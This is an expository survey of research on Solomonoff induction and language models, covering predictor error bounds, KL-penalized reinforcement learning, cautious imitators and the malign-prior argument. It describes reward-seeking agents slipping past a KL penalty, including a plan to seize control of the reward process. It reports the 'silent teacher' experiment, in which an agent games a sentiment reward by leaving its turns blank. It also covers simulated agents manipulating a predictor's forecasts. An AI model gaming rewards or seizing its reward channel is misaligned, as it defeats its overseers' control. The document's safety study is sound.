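In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that large language models do not approximate Solomonoff induction. According to them, log loss is lowest when the model reproduces its training distribution, and the formula does not list programs or weight them by $2^{-\text{length}}$. If developers filter the data or repeat some of it, the best predictor changes. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment with random programs, the preference for short programs came from how they generated the data.

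This follows from the mixture derivation, in which the weights are the task frequencies. It refutes the claim that log loss alone leads to Solomonoff induction, but does not show what a particular network has learned from particular data. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could carry out a bounded version of Solomonoff's procedure.

Wan and Mei combine a language model with an arithmetic decoder and a random seed to make programs that print a given text. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter these programs are, and their total weight is a lower bound on the text's universal probability. A better model raises this bound, but that does not show that the bound is close to the true value, because all the other programs might have far more weight. Wan and Mei's later version explicitly assumes that the bound is close.

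Zenil and colleagues think compression results are also weak evidence, because good compression may reflect only repetition and uneven frequencies. In a small experiment of theirs that illustrates this, each predictor saw 16 bits produced by a simple rule and had to predict the next 64.

| Predictor | Continuation correct | Log loss on next bit |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible rules, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.70 |
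| Compatible rules, weighted by program length | 65.4% | 1.81 |
| Context tree weighting | 53.8% | 0.81 |
| Small transformer | 54.4% | 6.89 |

Context tree weighting predicted the next bit better than the mixture weighted by program length, but was hardly better than chance at predicting the whole continuation. A method can therefore have lower next-bit loss without being better at identifying the rule. The equally weighted mixture did best on both measures, which suggests that the mixtures' advantage came from having a list of candidate rules, not from preferring short ones. The transformer had no such list and trained only on the 16 bits it had to continue, so its result is weak evidence about networks with broad training.

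### Tests on current language models

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of public language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with a mixture of 177,591 simple rules, such as "repeat 01" or "compute each digit from the previous two". The mixture gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions, so the simplest rules have about 117,000 times the weight of the most complex.

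The main measurement uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which is similar to Laplace's rule and predicts digits from their past frequencies. A mixture that gives this code a weight of one tenth needs at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.32, more bits than the code on any sequence. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the best language model needed 4.5 more bits than the code, the median model 36.5 more and the worst model 128 more. Guessing evenly among the three digits would take only 38 bits in total, so the worst model must have given high probability to the wrong digit many times.

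The limit of 3.32 bits applies only to this mixture, however. Solomonoff's predictor may trail the KT code by up to the length of the shortest program for that code, which would be more than 36.5 bits on many reference machines. On such a machine, a model could exceed the limit and still be close to a universal predictor. A more informative test is whether a model's deficit eventually stops growing. Over 256 digits, the deficits of the three models nearest the limit levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits, while those of three others kept growing. This suggests that some models lack a universal mixture's guarantee that the deficit stays bounded, though 256 digits are too few to be sure.

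A second test checked whether any weighted mixture of the 177,591 rules could produce the models' forecasts. In 80 of 91 cases no mixture could, because the models gave some probability to sequences that none of the rules can produce. The other 11 cases were too noisy to decide. Solomonoff's predictor would fail this test too, because it considers every computable source, including random ones.

The way the researchers read the forecasts is also a problem. They kept only the probabilities of the three digits and rescaled them to add up to 1, which discarded as much as 83 per cent of the total probability for one model. Larger models seemed to follow description length more closely in one family and less closely in another. When the researchers put a space after each digit, much of the trend in the first family disappeared. Zenil and colleagues conclude that they have not established an effect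 of scale in either direction.

The mixture theory gives a reason to expect poor results on such a test. A model trained on internet text should have a prior suited to the digit strings that people write, such as dates, prices and tables, and the frequency of these strings need not correspond to their program length on any machine chosen in advance. The evidence supports the claims that some ordinary networks have a simplicity bias and that networks can be trained towards universal prediction on a small scale. There is no comparable support for the claim that current language models already approximate Solomonoff induction. Their ability to adapt to unfamiliar data is consistent with that claim, but also with their being a broad mixture whose weights have little to do with program length.

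A better test would use sequences that statistical compressors compress equally poorly but that differ in the length of their shortest programs. For example, a short program can print the binary numbers one after another, but the 1978 Lempel–Ziv method fails to compress the resulting sequence. Because a well-known sequence like this may have been in the model's training data, the test would need sequences generated by new rules of many different lengths.

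Such tests evaluate only the network's own forecasts. Zenil and colleagues consider two recent frontier systems, Fable and Astra, better candidates for induction, though still limited, because, in their view, these systems also build explicit models such as programs and equations. A system that writes several programs, runs them and keeps those that fit the data is searching among explanations, but its network's log loss does not determine how it chooses between them.

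## Predictions in situations the training data rarely contain

Training lowers a predictor's average loss, and rare sequences hardly affect that average. A network can therefore closely match the ideal Bayesian mixture on average and still predict badly in an environment that produces one training sequence in a million. Even an exact mixture predicting human behaviour stays unsure what people would do in circumstances that have never occurred, and a system that seeks rewards can exploit that uncertainty.

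### How large the errors can be

Suppose the expected log loss of a trained predictor $\rho$ is at most $\eta$ bits above that of the mixture $\xi$, counted over a whole sequence and not per symbol. Li and Teng prove that in an environment with prior weight $w$, the total expected squared error of $\rho$ is at most

$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\Big)$$

Apart from the constant, the first term is the limit for the exact mixture. The second is the excess loss due to approximation. It has $w$ in the denominator because an environment that makes up a millionth of the mixture adds only a millionth of its own excess loss to the average. Under the universal prior, the second term is about $\eta\,2^K$ for an environment of complexity $K$.

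With $\eta = 0.001$ and $K = 20$, the constant is 1.097 and $\eta/w$ is 1,048.6, so the limit is 1.097 × (20 + 1,048.6), or about 1,172. The exact mixture's limit is 20 ln 2, or about 14. One more bit of complexity nearly doubles the first limit but adds only 0.7 to the exact mixture's. A single forecast can add at most 2 to the total squared error, so a limit of 1,172 allows the largest possible error on every one of the first 586 symbols.

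Li and Teng show with a simple construction that a much better bound is impossible. Suppose an environment prints a particular opening and then zeros forever, and the mixture gives this opening a probability of $2^{-20}$. Let $\rho$ copy the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it forecasts fifty-fifty for the next $N$ symbols, as long as the zeros continue. Each altered forecast adds at most one bit of loss and applies with a probability of at most $2^{-20}$ under the mixture, so together they raise the average loss by at most $N \times 2^{-20}$ bits. An allowed increase of 0.001 bits therefore leaves room for 1,048 altered forecasts. The environment always prints the opening, so each altered forecast adds 0.5 to the squared error there, for a total of 524.

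Li and Teng cover infinitely many environments by using openings that consist of $m$ ones, a zero and $m$ patternless bits. The mixture assigns such an opening a probability of at most a constant times the weight of the environment that prints it, so the term $\eta\,2^K$ is unavoidable up to a constant factor. They used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they say they checked. This construction is short enough to verify by hand.

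The average excess error, with environments weighted as in training, is at most $\eta \ln 2$, or 0.0007 in the example. Because the mixture's forecast is the weighted average of the environments' forecasts, the average squared error splits like a variance into the mixture's error and the distance between $\rho$ and the mixture. A benchmark that averages over many common tasks measures something close to this small average excess error.

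### When the mix of tasks changes

In use, a predictor may meet the same environments with different frequencies. Suppose none becomes more than $C$ times as common as it was in training. Li and Teng show that the average excess error, compared with the ideal predictor for the new frequencies, is then at most

$$\ln 2\,\big(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\big)^2$$

| $C$ | Exact mixture | Predictor with $\eta = 0.001$ |
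|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 12.0 |
| $2^{20}$ | 13.9 | 941 |

The last row includes the case where every test sequence comes from one environment of weight $2^{-20}$. Its limit is lower than the earlier one of 1,172, so the worst possible error in the example above is between 524 and 941. The theorem gives no guarantee for an environment that training left out, because no finite $C$ covers it.

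None of this shows that trained networks make errors this large. The bad predictor in the construction makes all its allowed error after one rare opening, and nothing suggests that ordinary training would find it. A network that has learned to continue runs of zeros after thousands of other openings would need extra parameters to stop doing so after this one. A rare environment that breaks a common pattern is more worrying, because storing the exception uses capacity that would lower the average loss more elsewhere. Li and Teng cite earlier studies of distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one. In those studies, average performance improved while performance on rare classes got worse.

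The result undermines the inference from a low average loss to good behaviour in a particular rare case. A gap of 0.001 bits per sequence is optimistic, since even the small networks trained on coin tosses were about 0.01 bits from the ideal. If a language model's gap were one bit per document, the limit for $K = 20$ would exceed a million.

A predictor trained on a finite sample may also give zero probability to an event it never saw. Suppose a learner must model a fair coin as either "always tails" or "heads one time in four". If all $m$ training tosses are tails, it chooses "always tails", and its expected log loss on later tosses is infinite. This happens with probability $2^{-m}$, so the expected loss averaged over training samples is infinite for every $m$. Squared error avoids this problem, and Li and Teng prove that the part of the error due to finite data shrinks exponentially with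 the number of training sequences. But the rate in their proof depends on the squared probability of the rarest sequence, so for 256 fair coin tosses the guarantee would require more than $2^{512}$ training sequences.

### Predicting people in unprecedented circumstances

A language model trained on human text predicts human behaviour. When something unprecedented happens, hypotheses that made the same predictions about all past behaviour can make different ones. A simplicity prior then gives noticeable weight to simple continuations, including ones that no person would choose.

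This does little harm if the model only imitates, because it will practically never produce a continuation with a probability of $2^{-100}$. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause extinction, and answer six arguments to the contrary. The danger increases when a second process searches for high reward among the behaviours to which the model assigns nonzero probability.

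Developers do something like this when they turn a language model into an assistant. Reinforcement learning changes the model's policy, its rule for choosing what to write, to earn more reward. To prevent extreme behaviour, developers add a penalty that keeps the new policy $\pi$ close to the original predictor $\beta$, usually using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected value of $\log_2(\pi/\beta)$. A policy that always takes an action to which $\beta$ gave a probability of 1/1,000 incurs a penalty of about 10 bits. If $\beta$ gave the action zero probability, the penalty is infinite.

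Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty measures a policy's distance from the predictor, not from the people the predictor imitates. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the predictor gives pressing it a probability of 0.001. The predictor is still an excellent imitator, since this error adds only 0.0014 bits to its log loss. A policy that presses the button every time receives a penalty of only 10 bits, although its divergence from the human policy is infinite.

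### How an extreme policy can stay within the penalty

Cohen and colleagues prove that unprecedented events weaken the penalty in general. Let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time. For every program that predicts human actions, there is an altered copy that behaves identically until $E$ happens and from then on searches for a plan with nearly the highest possible reward and follows it. The original and the copy gave the same probabilities to everything people did before $E$, so no amount of past data favours the original. The copy is longer by at most

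$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(u)+d$$

bits, where $U$ is the reward function, $u$ is a number that determines when the search may stop, and $d$ is the length of the code for searching and for Bayes' rule. After $E$, the altered copies together therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the mixture's weight. A policy that switches to the plan pays at most $\Delta$ bits in total, however long it then runs.

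Each part of $\Delta$ can be fairly small. Adding up rewards takes a very short program. The event can be just the step counter reaching a certain number, which takes about 40 bits to specify at a billion steps. The number $u$ is the target reward multiplied by the probability that the mixture gave to the history. A few dozen bits specify $u$ precisely enough to bring the plan within 1 per cent of the best achievable reward, even if the history had a log loss of a million bits. Cohen and colleagues describe $d$ as small, though it might still be a few thousand bits in an ordinary programming language.

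If $\Delta$ is 3,000 bits, a budget of 30 bits for one conversation is far too small for this switch. But a budget of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10,000 bits over a million tokens, which is more than enough. An agent can also imitate people closely at first and save its budget for later.

More training data barely helps, because in the theorem the data only determine which events count as unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. That event may be extremely far in the future, but the same point holds for the step counter without any wait, since going from a billion steps to a trillion adds only about 10 bits.

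The theorem shows that the penalty permits such a policy, but not that training would produce it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward involves bad behaviour, for instance because the surest way to keep the reward high is to take control of the process that assigns it. The altered copies also need unlimited time for their search, so a predictor that considers only fast programs might exclude them. It would still include simple habits that need no planning.

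Measuring the distance between policies differently would not help. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could carry out a plan 1 per cent of the time even if the original policy gave that plan zero probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even when the original policy imitates the trusted people perfectly.

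### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time, wrote the student's replies and also served as the original policy. After each reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for a happier student. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers designed the agent's network so that its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

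With the larger budget, the teacher learned to leave its turns blank. The student then gave blank replies too, each of which the classifier rated as neutral, worth 0.5. Blank turns are short, so many fit into one conversation, and the agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit more. It spent most of its budget on the first few blank turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With the smaller budget, the agent moved toward the same strategy but succeeded only some of the time.

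Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of conversations. It chose plain Mixtral over the agent with the smaller budget in 85 per cent of cases, and over the agent with the larger budget in 89 per cent. Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the total budget halved the divergence per token, but blank turns were as frequent as before with the smaller budget and more frequent with the larger one. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is low.

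A budget of 10 nats lets an agent concentrate on behaviour that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in one of every 22,000 training conversations. They conclude that Mixtral gives this simple behaviour too much probability. This is probably true, but they did not check the training data, and web text contains blank forms and broken transcripts.

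The experiment used one model, one artificial reward and seven training runs. The researchers discarded one run because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. The experiment shows that a reward-seeking agent can push a predictor into a simple and unhuman pattern while incurring little penalty. It does not test the claim that reward-maximising plans have short descriptions, because silence is simple for other reasons, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader suggested applying the penalty to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens. That might have penalised the silent teacher, but a predictor of summaries would be just as uncertain about unprecedented situations.

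### An imitator that asks for help

A mixture adds up the probabilities that its hypotheses give to an action, so one odd hypothesis is enough to make the action possible. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses the minimum instead. It ranks its models of the human demonstrator by current probability and keeps every model whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models it kept gives to that action. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

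Suppose three models of a driver have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The third model's probability is below 0.2 × 1, so only the first two count. The driver can either brake or accelerate. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two models' probabilities for it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. On an ordinary road, one model gives braking a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.8, so the imitator brakes with probability 0.8, accelerates with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.1. At an unfamiliar junction, one model gives braking 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the imitator takes each action with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.8.

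If the true model of the demonstrator is among the top models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an action the demonstrator would never take gets zero probability. The altered copies that caused problems for the mixture can now at worst make the imitator ask for help. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose using this imitator as the original policy in reinforcement learning. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is within the same divergence of the real demonstrator.

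The true model stays among the top models forever with a probability of at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. Setting $\alpha$ to a hundredth of $w$ makes this at least 99 per cent. The requests become rarer over time, because the expected sum of their cubed probabilities is at most

$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. The sum being finite does not mean that the requests ever stop. If the probability of a request at step $t$ were $t^{-0.4}$, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but there would be about 6,600 requests in the first million steps and no end to them after that.

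In a small simulation, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It considered about half a million models of the demonstrator, with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The clients needed a restaurant in only three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with about 4 per cent of the real decisions. This result is encouraging, but if all the models start with equal weight, the theoretical limit on the sum of cubes is about $2\times10^{50}$, which is too large to indicate much about how much help a practical system would need.

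A realistic model of a person makes this worse. If its program takes a million bits, $\alpha$ has to be below $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and the limit on requests contains a factor of about $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest letting the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while before it acts, so that the true model gains weight. This quickly removes models that often disagree with the true one, but leaves those that differ from it only in circumstances that have not yet arisen. The guarantees also assume that the true model is on the list, which they concede is often unrealistic. A demonstrator also has to be available at every step and know what to do in the unfamiliar situation.

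Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build caution into an agent that seeks rewards directly. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent thinks it could also receive a very large negative reward, $-L$. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from an untried scheme and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose. With $L = 1{,}000$, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst outcome cancels a gain of 1. Uncertainty about novel situations favours safety here, because the agent cannot rule out that an untried action leads to disaster.

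### Adding rare cases to the training data

Li and Teng's results suggest an easier remedy: training more often on rare tasks that matter. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training sequences comes from a chosen family of tasks, each task in the family is at most $1/\lambda$ times as common in a test on that family as it was in training. For a family that originally made up $2^{-20}$ of the data, the limit on average excess error is 941 when $\eta$ is 0.001. Raising the family's share to 1 per cent lowers the limit to about 6. Developers could also divide half of the training data among 500 rare families, which would give a limit of about 12 for each family and 0.76 for the original mix of tasks. These figures assume that the network still comes within 0.001 bits of the new mixture, which is harder when the data are more varied.

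Developers can also change the training objective. If each training sequence is labelled by category, they can minimise the excess loss in the worst category instead of the average. Without labels, they can minimise the average squared log loss of whole sequences, which gives large failures more weight. The error bound then contains the square root of $\eta/w$ instead of $\eta/w$, and a term that grows as the logarithm of the sequence length. However, $\eta$ now measures excess squared loss. A sequence with a loss of 1,000 bits has a squared loss of a million, so coming within 0.001 of the optimum is much harder than before.

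Targeted data works with existing training methods and doesn't require anyone to stand by once the system is in use. But someone has to think of the rare situation beforehand and know what the right behaviour would be. Adding one event to the data also leaves other simple events unprecedented. And a predictor trained on thousands of simulated emergencies may still assign some probability to people acting differently in a real one.

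An imitator that asks for help needs no such list, because disagreement among its models shows that a situation is unfamiliar. It is the only one of the two remedies that could work for hazards nobody has foreseen, but nobody yet knows how to build it at scale. The obvious substitute for the top models is an ensemble of separately trained networks, and in experiments, imitators that deferred to a person when such an ensemble disagreed were more robust. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and the imitator then takes the wrong action without asking for help. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where errors could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible hypotheses.

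## The argument that the universal prior can be manipulated

A program that imitates people until some event and then behaves differently normally needs code for the change, which makes it longer. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described programs that could change their behavior without such code. Each simulates a universe in which intelligent agents evolve and come to control what the program prints. The universal prior is malign if such programs have enough weight to sway forecasts that someone relies on.

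### How simulated agents could steer a forecast

The universal prior ignores running time, so a short program can simulate an enormous universe. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) uses Conway's Game of Life as an example. Its rules take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language, and Xu expects that a suitable starting pattern would eventually lead to intelligent life. To count as a hypothesis about data, the program also needs an output rule, such as printing the state of one particular cell at regular intervals.

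The inhabitants could discover that their laws of physics are simple. They might then infer that some short programs simulate their universe and print parts of it, so that their actions affect the universal prior. They would care about this if they wanted to influence other universes. Christiano supposes that some of them would study other civilisations, by simulation or by reasoning, and look for cases where someone uses a universal predictor to make an important decision. They would work out which data that predictor has received, and reproduce the data wherever a simple output rule might read it.

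A program that reads one of those places predicts the real data correctly, so it keeps its weight while failed hypotheses lose theirs. When a crucial prediction is due, the agents write something other than the real data. For example, an engineer might feed the predictor years of data and then ask which program a trusted expert would write next. The agents could supply a program that serves their own goals. In the most extreme case Xu considers, the program recreates the agents in the engineer's universe.

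For some data, the shortest program may work by simulating another universe. Xu compares this to a version of Python in which every letter of a command has to appear ten times in a row. Python's `exec` command runs any text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any long program in the modified language is to write `exec` with its letters repeated, followed by the program in ordinary Python. If the modified language had security features that Python lacks, these short programs would bypass them.

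The program doesn't need any extra bits to deviate after predicting correctly for a million steps. The agents' decision to deviate follows from their universe's laws and starting state, just as the weather there does. If the deviation were instead written into the code, the program would have to be longer than one that goes on predicting correctly.

### Counting the bits

The honest hypothesis is also a simulation, like the program that computed a whole universe to read one thermometer. It needs instructions for finding the camera or keyboard and translating physical events there into bits. Philosophers of induction call these instructions a bridge rule, and they can be long. To read a file from a simulated hard disk, for instance, a program has to specify where the disk is, how it moves and which magnetic pattern stands for a 1. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a proposal by the AI researcher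 Vanessa Kosoy, suggests that the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics.

The program with agents doesn't contain this information, because the agents find the camera themselves. However, they will probably imitate many data streams, and each stream gets only a share of the program's weight. If they divide their efforts equally among $2^{60}$ streams, the effect on each stream's weight is the same as making the program 60 bits longer. The figures in the following table are illustrative.

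| Part of the description | Honest program | Program with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting state | 1,000 | 300 |
| Location and format of the camera's data | 2,000 | 0 |
| An output rule that the agents control | 0 | 200 |
| Agents who decide to try | 0 | 20 |
| This camera's share of their efforts | 0 | 60 |
| The choice of this moment to deviate | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3,000 | 585 |

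With these figures, the program with agents has $2^{2415}$ times the weight of the honest one. Random events in the data do not change this ratio, since they add the same number of bits to both programs. The result reverses if the camera takes 400 bits to locate and a controllable output rule takes 1,500, because the honest program then needs 1,400 bits and the program with agents needs 1,885. The comparison depends mainly on whether it is harder to point to the camera or to describe an output rule that agents in a simple universe can control.

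Xu offers rough estimates for the agents' side. The rules of the Game of Life take about 4 bytes in the most favourable language, a starting pattern of 8 by 8 cells takes 8 bytes, and the output rule takes about 2. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Enthusiasts have found a pattern of only 10 cells that grows forever, but intelligent life requires much more than endless growth.

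Xu compares this total with the amount of information in the predictor's data, which he estimates at a megabyte or more. The data must show that someone is using a universal predictor for an important decision. But a program much shorter than a megabyte could also generate the data, by simulating the universe in which they arise. The relevant comparison is with the length of the shortest program that generates the data without manipulating the predictions, and nobody knows that length.

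Agents can also improve their odds by targeting only predictors whose reference machine gives the agents' universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine. Ignoring the others saves the agents 20 to 30 bits, an advantage Christiano calls the anthropic update. If only one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the rest saves another 10 bits.

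### Whether the agents can control the output

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* is a reply to Christiano by Cohen, who also co-wrote the work on unambitious agents. It considers a machine that computes on work tapes and writes its results to a separate output tape that it never reads. The output tape doesn't affect the simulated universe, so the universe's inhabitants cannot discover the output rule by experiment. If the machine has 80 output instructions, each either "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", there are $3^{80}$ possible rules, and choosing one takes 127 bits. For every rule that writes a 0 in some situation, an equally simple rule writes a 1 in the same situation.

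Christiano answers that the agents can guess the rule without knowing it. Programs in which they guess wrong print nonsense and soon lose their weight. Only the programs in which they guess right matter, and the penalty in bits reflects how rare those are. Swapping 0 and 1 halves the weight of both a particular agent program and the honest program. The agents can also try many guesses at once, and could encode their message in the energies of photons, in star-sized clumps of matter or in a quadrillion cameras, whereas nobody designed the disk in the engineer's computer to be easy for a Turing machine to find.

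The agents are at a disadvantage because they appear late. Simple output rules tend to start at the beginning of the universe, long before life exists, so by the time the agents appear, these rules will have printed a lot of output that doesn't match the engineer's data. Xu replies that a rule can start very late if its start time is a number with a short description. Christiano accepts that living late, in a universe full of other conspicuous things, counts against the agents, but he thinks their deliberate effort more than makes up for it.

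Cohen has a stronger objection. If it helps to concentrate on data that matter to decision-makers, a program can do that without containing any agents. It could take the universal prior, keep only the strings that someone uses for an important decision, and predict from those. Such a program would get the same advantage as the agents but would have no reason to deviate. Cohen estimated the cost of each part in bits:

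| Part of the description | Central guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| Output starts only after they can act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a usable output rule | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 | 1–12 |
| Direct program without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

The five guesses for the agents add up to 96 bits, compared with 30 for the direct program. Cohen later reduced the guess for the output rule to 25 bits, but the agents' total is still 51 bits higher. If these figures were right, the agents' share of the forecast would be less than one part in $10^{15}$. The ranges are wide enough to reverse the result, although Cohen thinks the errors are correlated and would partly cancel.

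Christiano disputes the comparison because a direct program has to define what makes a prediction important, and he finds it hard to imagine a definition simpler than some pattern the agents could create on purpose. A program could search for such a pattern as it would for any other landmark. Cohen's first impression was that the two kinds of search differ by only 8 to 15 bits. Christiano also notes that the last two guesses for the agents, 20 bits in total, imply that only about one civilisation in a million tries to influence predictors. He finds that surprisingly low but not indefensible, and says his main uncertainty about the whole argument is whether advanced civilisations would have the motive.

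The agents need not give up much to make the attempt. If a civilisation tries at random with a probability of 1 per cent, the weight of its programs falls by a factor of 100, which is only about 7 bits. Suppose the agents' programs start with a thousand times the weight of the honest one, or 99.9 per cent of the total. If the agents try only half the time, their share falls to 99.8 per cent. Xu suggests that if a hundred civilisations want different outcomes, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent, so that their efforts rarely cancel.

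### Predicting a predictor that nobody can run

The universal predictor is uncomputable, so agents in a computable universe cannot run it or simulate anyone who does. One critic of the argument concludes that the agents could only study computable approximations. People who want answers choose approximations that run quickly, and these give little weight to programs that simulate entire universes. The agents would then have influence only over the universal predictor, which they don't understand.

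*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses the tension between convergence and computability. This tension adds to the problem because agents who have studied one approximation can't assume their message will have the same effect on another.

Simulation is also circular, because the agents simulate an engineer whose predictor runs the agents' own universe, in which they simulate the engineer, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, because the simulations also include galaxies and other programs unrelated to the message. By the time the agents' simulation reaches the moment when the engineer's predictor reads their message, that moment may be far in their own past.

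Defenders of the argument reply that one can manipulate a process without running a copy of it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government may guess how ministers decide whom to trust, and exploit that, without simulating the cabinet. The agents might reason in the same general way about what kinds of civilisations exist and how they build predictors. This seems possible for a broad strategy, but it is less convincing for the exact next bits of one camera's footage, which depend on details that general reasoning leaves out.

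One could instead give all the programs access to an oracle that answers questions about programs like themselves, and answers randomly when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. If agents use its answers to choose their message, the message may be predictable only as random noise, and would then convey nothing. Other arrangements have several consistent outcomes, some of which convey information. Nobody in the debate has given a complete model of the agents, engineer and predictor that would settle which case applies.

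### A simpler argument about simulations

David Matolcsi argued in 2024 that the malign prior argument is a special case of a simpler one. If many civilisations simulate people at the moment of an important decision, then someone facing such a decision has reason to suspect that they are in a simulation, and to consider what the simulators want. This reasoning doesn't involve Turing machines or program length.

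*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) considers whether the predictor is making a mistake at all. Wyeth at first thought it wasn't. If the universal predictor gives weight to the possibility of simulation, perhaps we should too, and then nobody is attacking it. He partly changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that anything computes it. It treats data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust as no stranger than data from a computer's camera. We know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is also part of it, but the universal prior doesn't include this knowledge.

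As a result, the predictor treats its own situation as a coincidence that needs explaining. The hypothesis that nobody is manipulating the data needs extra bits to pick out a thinking machine from all the other places where data might originate. Simulators who want to influence decisions would choose such places anyway, so the hypothesis that they exist needs fewer of these bits. Wyeth compares this to telling someone who believes that minds are separate from matter that it's surprising to be conscious rather than a rock, and that a conscious creator who takes an interest in them therefore probably made the world.

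In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai compares two universes with the same laws. One contains the real planet, and the other contains a civilisation that runs a trillion physical reconstructions of it. Each description consists of the laws, a starting state and a pointer to a place. The laws are the same in both, so they make no difference to the comparison, and there is no obvious reason for a reconstruction to need a longer pointer than the real planet. The intricate equipment in the second universe doesn't lengthen its description either, because it develops from the starting state.

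However, the trillion copies do not multiply the weight by a trillion. Choosing one of a trillion equally likely places takes about 40 bits, and by Kraft's inequality the weights of all the pointers into a universe add up to at most 1. More copies increase the weight only by taking up a larger share of that total.

The simulators must also choose when to intervene. Fewer than $2^{30}$ moments have a description shorter than 30 bits, so moments with such short descriptions become rarer as time passes. Each one that passes without an intervention is evidence against the simulators who would have acted then, and Wyeth concludes that the predictor should eventually stop predicting interference. But this could take a very long time, and Wei Dai points out that simulators can restart simulations they have finished with, using the latest real data.

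Wyeth lists many requirements for the simulators. Their universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and have computing power to spare. If several civilisations compete, they may also have to coordinate, although none can run the universal predictor to find out what the others will do. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

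In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested that a better decision theory would solve the problem, because simulators gain nothing by simulating an agent that never gives in to them, so such an agent has no reason to expect them to do so. Another replied that the agent would see malign hypotheses as its own beliefs about what will happen, not as threats, and that any decision theory needs beliefs.

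### Kosoy's diagnosis

Xu describes the Solomonoff prior as very strange, and treats its lack of a penalty for running time as part of the problem. In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy objects that the danger doesn't depend on this odd notion of simplicity. In her view it requires three things: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the reasoner's own observations, and enough intelligence to work out which civilisations exist in simple universes. Any powerful learner needs the first, and she thinks it dangerous to rely on the learner being too weak for the third, which leaves the direct reference to the reasoner's own observations as the one to remove.

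She illustrates this with a being called the Holy One, whom seven wizards summon to save their world. The laws of that world are simple and can be explained without simulators, but the being also wonders why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. The hypothesis that simulators are interested in the Holy One explains that very well, and the being ends up serving the simulators instead of the wizards. One reader answered that no argument about distant universes would persuade him to stab his family. Kosoy replied that people do counterintuitive things because they believe a god will send them to heaven or hell.

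Her remedy is to state hypotheses about the whole world and to work out where the agent's own computation runs when evaluating them. No hypothesis then needs extra description length for a bridge rule, so simulators lose their advantage in explaining one. This might not eliminate malign hypotheses, but it could bring the correct hypothesis close enough to them in probability for other safeguards to work.

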